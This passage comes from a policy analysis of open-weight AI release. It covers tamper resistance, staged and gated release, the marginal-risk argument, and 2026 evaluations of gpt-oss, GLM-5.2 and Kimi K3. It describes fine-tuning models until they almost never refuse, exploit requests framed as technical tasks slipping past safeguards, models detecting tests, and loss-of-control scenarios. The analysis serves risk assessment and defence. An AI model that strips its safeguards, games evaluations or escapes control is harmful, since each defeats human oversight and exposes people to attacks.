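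Later work has not removed these doubts. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading unlearning methods. It considers research on mathematical guarantees promising, but nobody has demonstrated such guarantees on a frontier model. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes a related claim in its title. If that is right, a regulator could not certify a model as tamper-resistant based only on a developer's proof that it removed the information.

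Some developers have begun to use these techniques. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives OpenAI's gpt-oss models as an example, and says OpenAI also fine-tuned them adversarially and found that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. Casper and colleagues found no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported similar tests before release. According to the Centre for Future Generations, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss's release, without comparable evaluations. Most publishers would therefore have to start collecting the evidence a panel would want.

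### How much engineering could improve the score

If tamper resistance worked perfectly, Larkfield could earn points for alignment and for preventing harmful changes. Its failures would fall from five to three, and its best possible score on the equally weighted deployment factors would rise from 38% to 63%. Filtering might also improve its score for direct catastrophe, at least for biological weapons. Neither would improve its scores for traceability, use in other countries or shutdown, because those depend on who has the model and what Larkfield can do about it.

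Filtering could help more by keeping a model out of the high-concern tier. A medium-concern developer needs no permit to publish unless its model reaches 80% on a designated benchmark, and a model that never learned the relevant biology should score poorly on a biology benchmark. But the developer has to decide to filter before training. Larkfield's finished model has already learned the material, so Larkfield would have to train a new one.

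A developer could exploit this route by filtering out only the topics on the benchmark and leaving other dangerous knowledge in place. Under the draft, intentionally sabotaging a benchmark score to avoid scrutiny is a misdemeanour. Honest filtering shouldn't count as sabotage, since the low score would reflect what the model can't do. The agency would need unpublished questions and tests on fine-tuned versions of the model to tell the two apart.

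### More limited kinds of release

Developers can offer some of the benefits of open weights without immediately publishing the weights to everyone. None of the four arrangements below starts as an open-weight release, but two may end in one.

| Arrangement | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Structured access | Researchers can experiment while the developer controls the weights | Users can't run the model privately or keep a copy |
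| Gated download | Approved users can run, study and modify the model themselves | Other people have no access, and approved users can't share the weights |
| Staged release | Everyone may eventually get the weights if earlier stages go well | Most users wait, and the last stage may never come |
| Delayed publication | Everyone gets the weights after a set period | The model is older when people can build on it |

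**Structured access** would be the easiest to approve. Larkfield could let researchers examine the model's internals on its own computers, where it could keep logs, restrict changes and end the experiment if needed. Mowshowitz suggests that the agency could offer permits for narrow deployments, such as research, with looser standards than for deployment to the general public. Filtering would also work well here. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without certain dual-use knowledge, then let only trusted users connect it to a database containing that knowledge.

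The main disadvantage is that researchers would depend on the developer they are studying. Larkfield could reject a critic or withdraw the model before anyone had repeated an experiment. Letting an independent body decide who gets access would reduce the problem. A hospital would gain less, because it would still have to send patient data to a computer it doesn't control.

**A gated download** would solve the hospital's problem by letting it run the model itself. Larkfield would know who received the weights, could choose recipients in countries with adequate laws, and could forbid risky modifications. These measures would improve three of the scores that Mowshowitz sets at zero. Shutdown would remain weak because Larkfield could require a recipient to delete its copy but would have trouble proving that it had. The risk of a leak also grows quickly with the number of recipients, as the earlier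 calculation about 200 laboratories showed, so a panel would have good reason to approve a release to ten hospitals but refuse one to a thousand.

**A staged release** would give the agency more evidence before it made an irreversible decision. Larkfield might start with a hosted service, then give the weights to a small group of verified recipients, and apply to publish only if both stages went well. NTIA supports part of this reasoning. It considers closed models good indicators of what open models will later be able to do, and recommends auditing some closed models that are more capable than any open one.

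But a safe year as a hosted service is only limited evidence that the model would be safe to publish. Larkfield's filters may have prevented misuse that would follow publication, so the agency would still need tests without them. The last stage is also an ordinary open release. Larkfield would have better evidence about the danger by then, but no more control over other people's copies than if it had published the weights on the first day.

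Delaying publication gives researchers time to study a model's risks and defenders time to prepare. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* accepts that risks are better understood behind the frontier because models there are more familiar, but opposes keeping open models there as a precaution. The drawback of delay is that users get older models. If a developer six months behind the frontier had to wait another year, its users would always get models 18 months behind.

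Under the Center's draft, a delay would help most with a model that was high-concern only because it was near the frontier, since it should drop out of the tier as better models appear. Larkfield's model, however, entered the tier by scoring 83% on a benchmark, and it would still score 83% a year later. Larkfield would have to persuade the agency to raise the threshold, and the agency would have no duty to raise it.

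Larkfield's decision to wait would also not bind anyone else. MIRI (2024), a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, told NTIA that a wide variety of actors would become able to train and share models comparable to the leading closed ones of the time. If one of these actors published a model as capable as Larkfield's during the delay, anyone who wanted that capability could download it, and keeping Larkfield's weights private would offer much less protection.

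## What is the marginal-risk argument for open release?

Whether refusing Larkfield a permit would protect anyone depends partly on what other developers have already published. Under the marginal-risk argument, a government should count only the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do, and should restrict the release only if that harm exceeds the benefits that would be lost.

The idea had wide support by 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" in favour of judging openness by marginal risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, applies a similar test to companies' safety frameworks in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), describing them as especially valuable for models that are more than a "similarly effective alternative to existing tools". People agree much less about how to calculate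 marginal risk.

### The argument and its formula

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A restriction on publishing a model can prevent only harm that would not happen without the publication.
2. People who want to do harm already have other means, such as search engines, ordinary software, closed models and weights that are already public. Some of the harm that critics attribute to a release would therefore happen anyway.
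3. Publication also has benefits, which a restriction would remove.
4. A government should therefore restrict a release only if the harm it adds is greater than the benefits lost.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is a factual claim that may hold for only some kinds of harm. The conclusion also depends on an unstated moral assumption that added harm and lost benefits are the right things to compare.

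Marginal risk is the difference between two probabilities:

**ΔR = P(H | B, release) − P(H | B, no release)**

- **H** is a specific harm in a specific period, such as a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people within five years.
- **B** is the baseline, meaning the tools, information and defences that exist without the release.
- **P(H | B, release)** is the probability of the harm if the developer publishes the weights. It includes the effects of modified versions and of anything defenders do in response.
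- **P(H | B, no release)** is the probability of the same harm if the developer does not publish them.
- **ΔR** is the marginal risk.

The argument supports a restriction only when ΔR × S is greater than V, where S is the severity of the harm and V is the value of the lost benefits in the same units.

If the probability of the attack is 2.0% without the release and 2.3% with it, the marginal risk is 0.3 percentage points. This is a 15% relative increase, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends the absolute figure, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The marginal risk can be negative if a published model helps defenders more than attackers.

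Under "no release," Larkfield might still sell access to a hosted version of the model. Some customers would get around that version's refusals, and their misuse belongs in the second probability. In that case, the marginal risk of publishing is only the difference in risk between the open version and the hosted one.

### Six steps for estimating it

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) divides the estimate of marginal risk into six steps based on threat modelling in computer security. One of its two worked cases is sexual imagery made by altering pictures of someone without that person's consent.

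| Step | What the analyst must establish | Altered intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do the harm, how, and with what resources | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures |
| Existing risk | How much of the harm happens without open models | People had long used Photoshop for this, and one Telegram bot running older AI techniques made over 100,000 images |
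| Existing defences | How society already limits the harm | Platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit coordinates takedowns, but the software has spread too widely to control |
| Evidence of added risk | What open models make easier than existing tools and closed models do | Users can fine-tune a model to depict a particular person, non-experts can then use it easily, and real victims have come forward |
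| Ease of new defences | How well defenders could adapt | Stopping the spread of general image models is generally not feasible, because many run on a phone or laptop, but authorities can act against versions made for this purpose |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | Models already released will stay in use, and people can share images on anonymous or encrypted platforms |

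Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models add considerable risk here. But their analysis doesn't support banning new image models, since the existing ones would remain in circulation. They favour action against the specially made versions and the people who distribute the images.

In their other case, the use of AI to find security flaws in software, they judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws first, and the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open model. Closed models were not clearly safer. ChatGPT and Llama 2 both identified the same recent flaw in a piece of code, and a provider can't easily tell whether such a request comes from a criminal or a programmer checking their own work. This judgement, made in February 2024, assumed that defenders would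 keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. A model that can exploit flaws on its own would need a new analysis.

Kapoor and colleagues also graded seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. A 2023 study of biological weapons by Gopal and colleagues fully covered only the first step, identifying the threat that untrained people could obtain pandemic pathogens. It did not compare the model's help with information already on the internet. A 2023 study of disinformation by Musser showed that AI makes propaganda cheaper to write but left out the cost of distributing it, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably much larger.

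The one complete study, by Thiel and colleagues, concerned computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. They found that photorealistic ones made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined, and that most of these were made with Stable Diffusion, an open image model. They then assessed the defences and their weaknesses.

An incomplete grade means that a study doesn't establish added risk on its own, not that the risk is low. Seven studies are also too few to represent a whole field, and because these appeared between 2019 and 2023, they provide little evidence about today's models.

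Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework offers no method for weighing benefits against risks and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also left out scenarios in which an AI system takes control from humans.

### How NTIA applied the idea

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) defines marginal risk more strictly. A risk counts only if it meets three conditions:

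- It is greater when the weights of a large model are public than when they are private.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models.
- Future releases would add to the risk from weights that are already public.

Good advice from a new open model on growing a dangerous virus adds no marginal risk if users can easily get the same advice from a hosted model, a search engine, or an older open model. In 2024, NTIA thought that no model of any kind gave more help with biological weapons than the internet did. It expected this might change with models that had specialised training data or were better at multi-step reasoning.

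NTIA had trouble applying its third condition. Most research examines models already released, so it reveals little about future ones. The agency warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the dangerous model was released.

NTIA's *Recommendations* therefore take no final position. The agency found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate at the time or that they never would be. It preferred monitoring to a ban partly because a ban would stop some of the research that could settle the question. It would consider intervening once marginal risks "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits, which is a higher threshold than the formula sets.

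This approach depends on having enough warning. NTIA uses the term "policymaking runway" for the open-weight lag, the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and in an open one. Casper and colleagues cite research that puts the lag at 6 to 12 months, which is short for a government that has to collect evidence, agree on what it means and pass a rule.

The executive order that commissioned NTIA's report covered only models with at least tens of billions of weights. People make abusive images with much smaller models, so the report's definition left out a misuse with some of the clearest evidence of marginal risk.

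The agency rejected one common use of the argument. It wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another unsafe model, and that governments should manage the risks of both.

### What a restriction would lose

Supporters of open release who measure a new model's risk against the open models already available have to measure its benefit the same way. If the model adds little risk because people can already download one that is just as good, it probably adds little benefit for the same reason.

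The evidence that open weights are beneficial is strongest for independent research. Kapoor and colleagues list studies that relied on them, including one in which researchers used open models to develop attacks that also worked on closed ones. Open weights also let scientists repeat an experiment on exactly the same model, whereas companies regularly retire their closed models. Another group simulated human behaviour online, including toxic speech, and the filters on most closed models would have suppressed the results.

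But the list doesn't show how much of this work researchers could have done through structured access. Some questions, such as how biases in the training data affect a model, also require access to the data. The studies used models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, which are weak by current standards, so a restriction on only the highest tiers would leave models like these open.

Open weights help competition mainly by letting a small company build a product without paying to train a model. Training the Llama 2 series took 3.3 million hours of computing on Nvidia chips, which would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. A supplier also cannot cut off a competitor that has its own copy of the model. However, Kapoor and colleagues say the size of the economic benefits is largely undocumented. NTIA relies partly on the history of open-source software, which it credits with adding trillions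 of dollars to the world economy. It doubts that open weights will much weaken the leading companies' hold on advanced models, because few others have enough computing power. It also notes that a large company might publish a model to set the industry's standards and entrench its own position.

Users such as hospitals gain privacy by running the model on their own computers, so this benefit needs less statistical evidence. The benefit is weaker if they rent the computers from a cloud provider, although the developer still doesn't see their data.

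Open weights also spread control over what AI systems will say and do. The developer of a closed model decides this alone. Outside developers who retrained Qwen 2, an open model, were able to change its answers on Taiwan and Xinjiang. Kapoor and colleagues add that relying on one product makes everyone vulnerable to the same fault. They compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, security flaws that affected a large share of the world's computers because so many used similar processors. Having more models to choose from should reduce that danger, though NTIA points out that one very popular open model could create the same dependence.

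NTIA's *Policy Approaches* adds that restrictions could lead investment and skilled people to leave the country that imposes them, and that narrow restrictions would probably do less harm than broad ones.

The formula requires the benefits of open release (V) and the added expected harm (ΔR × S) to be in the same units, but nobody has a good way to measure research, privacy and dispersed control on the same scale as a small chance of mass death. NTIA declined to say whether the marginal risks of open models exceeded their benefits overall.

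### The choice of baseline

Critics object that an analyst can get almost any answer by choosing the baseline. Suppose the probability of a serious AI-assisted attack in the next five years would be 1% with the technology of 2023, is 4% with the models released so far, and would be 4.2% if Larkfield published its weights. Larkfield's release adds 3.2 percentage points if the baseline is 2023 and 0.2 if it is today. A regulator that allows an increase of no more than one point would refuse the release under the 2023 baseline and approve it under today's.

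*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about which kind of baseline they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some compare their models with human performance instead. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to comparisons with competitors' models.

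The best reply is that the two baselines measure different things. To find out what withholding Larkfield's model would achieve, the regulator should compare publication with a world that contains everything except that model, which gives a difference of 0.2 points. The 2023 baseline helps the regulator judge whether AI as a whole has become too dangerous. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a baseline of the second kind. It estimates the risk of an attack, such as ransomware against a small business, first assuming that AI gives the attacker no significant help and then assuming that all attackers use AI fully. The difference is the total risk that AI adds, which is much more than any one release adds.

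Even with the right baseline, a regulator can easily underestimate the effect of publishing one more model. Williams and colleagues set out three conditions under which a second dangerous model of equal ability adds no risk of misuse:

- Criminals already know about the first model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing by using the two together.

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. A terrorist may not know that an obscure model exists or how to run it, but would hear about a release by a famous company.

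An accurate forecast of the baseline would also count similar models that other developers may publish soon. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count these models, each might behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

### Small increases that add up

Every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Each model in a series can therefore add an acceptable amount of risk while the total becomes unacceptable, which several researchers call the "boiling frog" problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this to open weights and calls judging each open release against the previous one a "slippery slope". A LessWrong post, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that a developer could evade any limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps.

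Williams and colleagues illustrate the problem with a legal example. A miner works at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can truthfully say that the miner would have become ill even without its mine, so its marginal contribution was zero. Some courts would still hold all five liable. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers.

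Defenders of the argument can point out that some industries routinely compare new risks with existing ones. Under a principle used in European transport regulation, a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing ones. But that rule allows no increase in risk, so it can't produce the gradual rise that critics fear.

A better reply is that refusing the latest release does not reduce the risk from earlier ones. If the total is too high, the government needs measures that reduce it, such as stronger defences. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. A regulator could also keep a fixed baseline alongside the moving one and limit the total increase in risk since a given year. This would answer most of the objection, but the last developer to apply would have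 reason to complain if its model were refused because of risks that earlier models created.

### Missing evidence and permanent decisions

In 2024, the lack of evidence of marginal risk counted in favour of leaving weights unrestricted, but it should count for little if few people have looked for it properly. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations still do not compare open models systematically with the alternatives. Even a careful comparison on the day of release may soon be out of date, because other people will fine-tune the model. Frontier models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes the results less reliable.

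Experience after release is also weak evidence when the harm is rare. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from zero to 2%. The chance of three years without one is still 0.98³, or about 94%, so that record would hardly distinguish this model from a harmless one, and by then nobody could recall the weights.

Uncertainty also doesn't make the expected risk zero. If an official thinks a release has a 90% chance of adding no risk and a 10% chance of adding one percentage point to the probability of some harm, the expected increase is 0.1 percentage points. If the harm could kill millions of people, that increase may be enough to outweigh the benefits of release.

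Supporters of open release can reply that the benefits are just as uncertain, and that a rule against publishing anything until someone proves it safe would stop nearly every release. They can also cite NTIA's point that research on open models is one way to get the missing evidence. These are good reasons to leave weights open when the possible harm is limited and recoverable, as with phishing emails, but much weaker ones for biological weapons, where the decisive evidence might be an attack. Developers can collect some evidence safely by testing corrupted versions before release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI gave more weight to comparisons with existing models than it had for earlier releases, because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after release.

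### Loss of control

The argument works best for harms that existed before AI. An analyst can estimate the baseline rate of ransomware attacks from past incidents and then ask how much a model adds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that there is no such baseline for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can't stop it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using marginal risk mainly for harms that AI makes worse, rather than new ones such as rogue AI.

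The formula still works in principle. For the first system capable of escaping human control, the second probability is zero, so the marginal risk is the whole risk. The difficulty comes with later systems. A terrorist who already has one capable model may gain little from another, but every system that might escape adds another chance of disaster. In an example from Williams and colleagues, two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a loss of control, so the combined probability is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, almost double that of one model. They add that several escaped systems might make one another more dangerous.

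A developer's marginal risk can look small when the total risk is already very high. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* imagines three developers, each with an 80% chance of building a superintelligent system, and assumes that the first such system has a 90% chance of killing everyone. The total risk is (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9, or about 89%. With only two developers, it is (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9, or about 86%. Each developer could therefore claim to add only about 3 percentage points and see little reason to stop, although all three could remove the entire risk by stopping together. The commenter accepts that the calculation ignores this possibility.

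Publishing weights complicates the estimate further, because many people can then run and modify the model without supervision. The risk grows with the number of modified versions if each might fail for its own reasons, but grows much less if they would all fail for the same reason. A regulator would also have to estimate whether a refusal would persuade other developers to hold back, and none of the six steps produces that estimate.

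## How much risk have recent open-weight releases added?

Nobody has directly measured how much risk recent open-weight releases have added. Researchers have good evidence of what the models can do, especially in hacking, where by mid-2026 the best open models performed like the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. They know much less about whether the models help people do things they otherwise could not. The largest trial of that question in a biology laboratory used closed models from mid-2025 and found no significant difference on its main outcome. Harm is the hardest to measure because nobody can monitor what people do with private copies of a model.

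### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the most dangerous version that a well-equipped attacker could produce. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI fine-tuned its own model for harm and compared the result with models people could already use, to estimate the marginal risk of release. Developers of earlier open models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

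The imagined attacker had technical skill, good training software and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own training tools. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and found that it kept its general abilities. They also trained versions for biology and for hacking.

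For biology, they gave the model a web browser and specialist datasets. Its weakest skill was finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into real procedures for the model to find. They then ran four tests.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
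| Finding errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

The fine-tuned model outscored the human experts on the long answers but fell short of experts at debugging procedures. o3 was itself below OpenAI's "High" level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

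For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The trained model did slightly better than the original on a separate set of professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. Both scored below o3. The researchers also tried the models in five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty. Without hints, every model failed in all of them.

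Most of the failures came from the model wasting time on slow commands, mishandling its tools or abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. Repeated attempts could make up for some of these errors. The researchers estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional set if given 367 attempts at each challenge. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would risk detection.

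SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned versions performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for these tests. There was no comparable outside testing for hacking, although the researchers thank several outside groups for feedback. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field.

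OpenAI judged the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss to be small. The comparison with other open models may even overstate that risk, because the researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss, and DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 would probably have scored higher after the same fine-tuning. But the training data was limited and the software around the model was simple, so a patient attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Most of the tests also used harmless substitutes for dangerous work, and nobody knows how much a three-point difference in scores would change the probability of an attack.

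OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's original training, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. Halving the datasets was a much milder safeguard than the filtering by O'Brien and colleagues.

The researchers also raised the "boiling frog" objection to relying on marginal risk alone, which is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. They thought that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

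### The open-weight lag

Open-weight models have become more capable since gpt-oss. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in April 2026, scores 151.6. OpenAI's findings about gpt-oss are therefore little evidence of how much risk later open models added.

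In May 2026, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the leading closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day in that period, Epoch took the highest-scoring open model available and calculated the lag as the time since the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

This test is lenient toward open models. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the comparisons. If an open model had to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored above GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released on 18 November), so by the stricter test it was at least five months behind when it came out. It may have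 caught up with Gemini 3 Pro or a newer model by the looser test, because the margins of error overlap.

Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, found an example of the first problem. The Chinese company Z.ai placed its open model GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software-engineering test. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

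According to the newsletter Interconnects, both organisations give an incomplete picture. They run coding tests in a simple standard setup, whereas developers train models to work inside more elaborate programs such as Claude Code. The choice of benchmarks also strongly affects CAISI's overall score.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with those of frontier models. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from some a data analyst could do to some that usually need ten years' experience in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months before it, at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

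AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack without help. The attack takes 32 steps on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI's range of four to seven months comes from this result and the one for short tasks. V4-Pro did worse on this test than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not itself led the field, so the range understates how far V4-Pro lags on long attacks.

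AISI limits its conclusion to hacking because it tested nothing else. A model's skill at finding software flaws doesn't show how well it can help with a biological virus, since its developer may have favored code when choosing training data. AISI also warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large improvement in hacking that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

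Other estimates are broadly similar. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research, using 291 tasks, put the lag in offensive hacking at 5.7 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the hacking lag at six to seven months in October 2026, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. Epoch AI bases its hacking index on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw).

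| Source | Test | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, leading open models | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter test |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attack | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2, more than 7 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
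| Lyptus Research, as reported by The Decoder | Offensive hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

It is unclear whether open models' lag behind closed models in hacking is shrinking. AISI had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so its July figure was lower. Epoch's October figure is higher, but it comes from different tests and may partly reflect the closed models' advance in April.

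Open models have come this close with modest computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, published in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is less than a tenth of Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-5, which scores only two points higher. Kimi K2.5's estimated total is also below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a seventeenth of the FRONTIER Act's, but above the Center for AI Policy's threshold for medium concern.

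### What the lag leaves out

Marginal risk depends on what people can get models to do, which the lag in capabilities doesn't measure. CAISI tested the hacking ability of the leading American models without the outside filters that ordinary customers face. A criminal using an open model faces no such filters, so a release can add risk even if a better closed model has been on sale for months.

Low prices can also add risk. AISI calculated that a full run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the cost of one Opus run, although V4-Pro would usually not get as far. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and running a model on private hardware may cost more or less.

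The lag can also exaggerate a release's effect because it doesn't account for open models already available. The tests of Kimi K3 allow a direct comparison with one of those models.

### Tests of the strongest open models of 2026

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes released their first results four days before that deadline, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institutes could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

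One of these, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses. The strongest closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the best closed models had completed it in six or seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The test network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting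 off alarms, and a deliberately planted route to the goal.

Kimi K3's improvement over GLM-5.2 is the closest available measure of what publishing it would add to the capabilities of open models. The improvement was eight percentage points on one test and six steps on the other, about six weeks after GLM-5.2 came out. Neither increase is alarming alone, but a few such increases would bring open models to the level of the best closed ones on the same tests. A year earlier, gpt-oss and o3 had both failed in all of OpenAI's simulated networks unless they received hints, though those networks were different, so the results can't be compared exactly.

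Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. CAISI found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2. The model refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks, but it never refused to develop an exploit when the request was framed as a technical task. Because CAISI didn't remove the model's safety training, these results show only the minimum help a determined user could get.

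The evidence on biology is much weaker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese models CAISI had tested. The test did not measure whether the answers were correct. A detailed wrong answer might waste an attacker's time, so the result is evidence of how readily GLM-5.2 answers such questions, not of its ability.

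Z.ai reported no results of its own for hacking or safeguards when it published GLM-5.2. For GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company published scores on two hacking benchmarks and held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. This short staged release gave defenders some warning, but two weeks is little time to repair flaws in software that millions of people use.

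In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The victim would need to click only once. Firefox's developers publish fixes before the corresponding update reaches users, so anyone can study a fix to work out the flaw and attack people who don't have the update yet.

Closed models could already do similar work. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and that Anthropic's publicly available models could also build some with their safeguards off. Epoch's finding therefore adds little to what is known about AI's technical limits. It matters for marginal risk because anyone can download GLM-5.3, whereas Anthropic can enforce safeguards on its own models. Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models added little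 risk in hacking, but models couldn't do this work then, so that judgement needs revising. Browser makers can still reduce the danger by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

None of these evaluations repeats OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, in which it fine-tuned the model for harm. The institutes' reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 don't describe any such attempt. AISI adds that its results probably slightly underestimate what GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro can do, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. The published results for the strongest open models of 2026 are therefore closer to a minimum estimate than to a worst-case one.

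### A laboratory trial with novices

A model that can pass a biology test may still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off.

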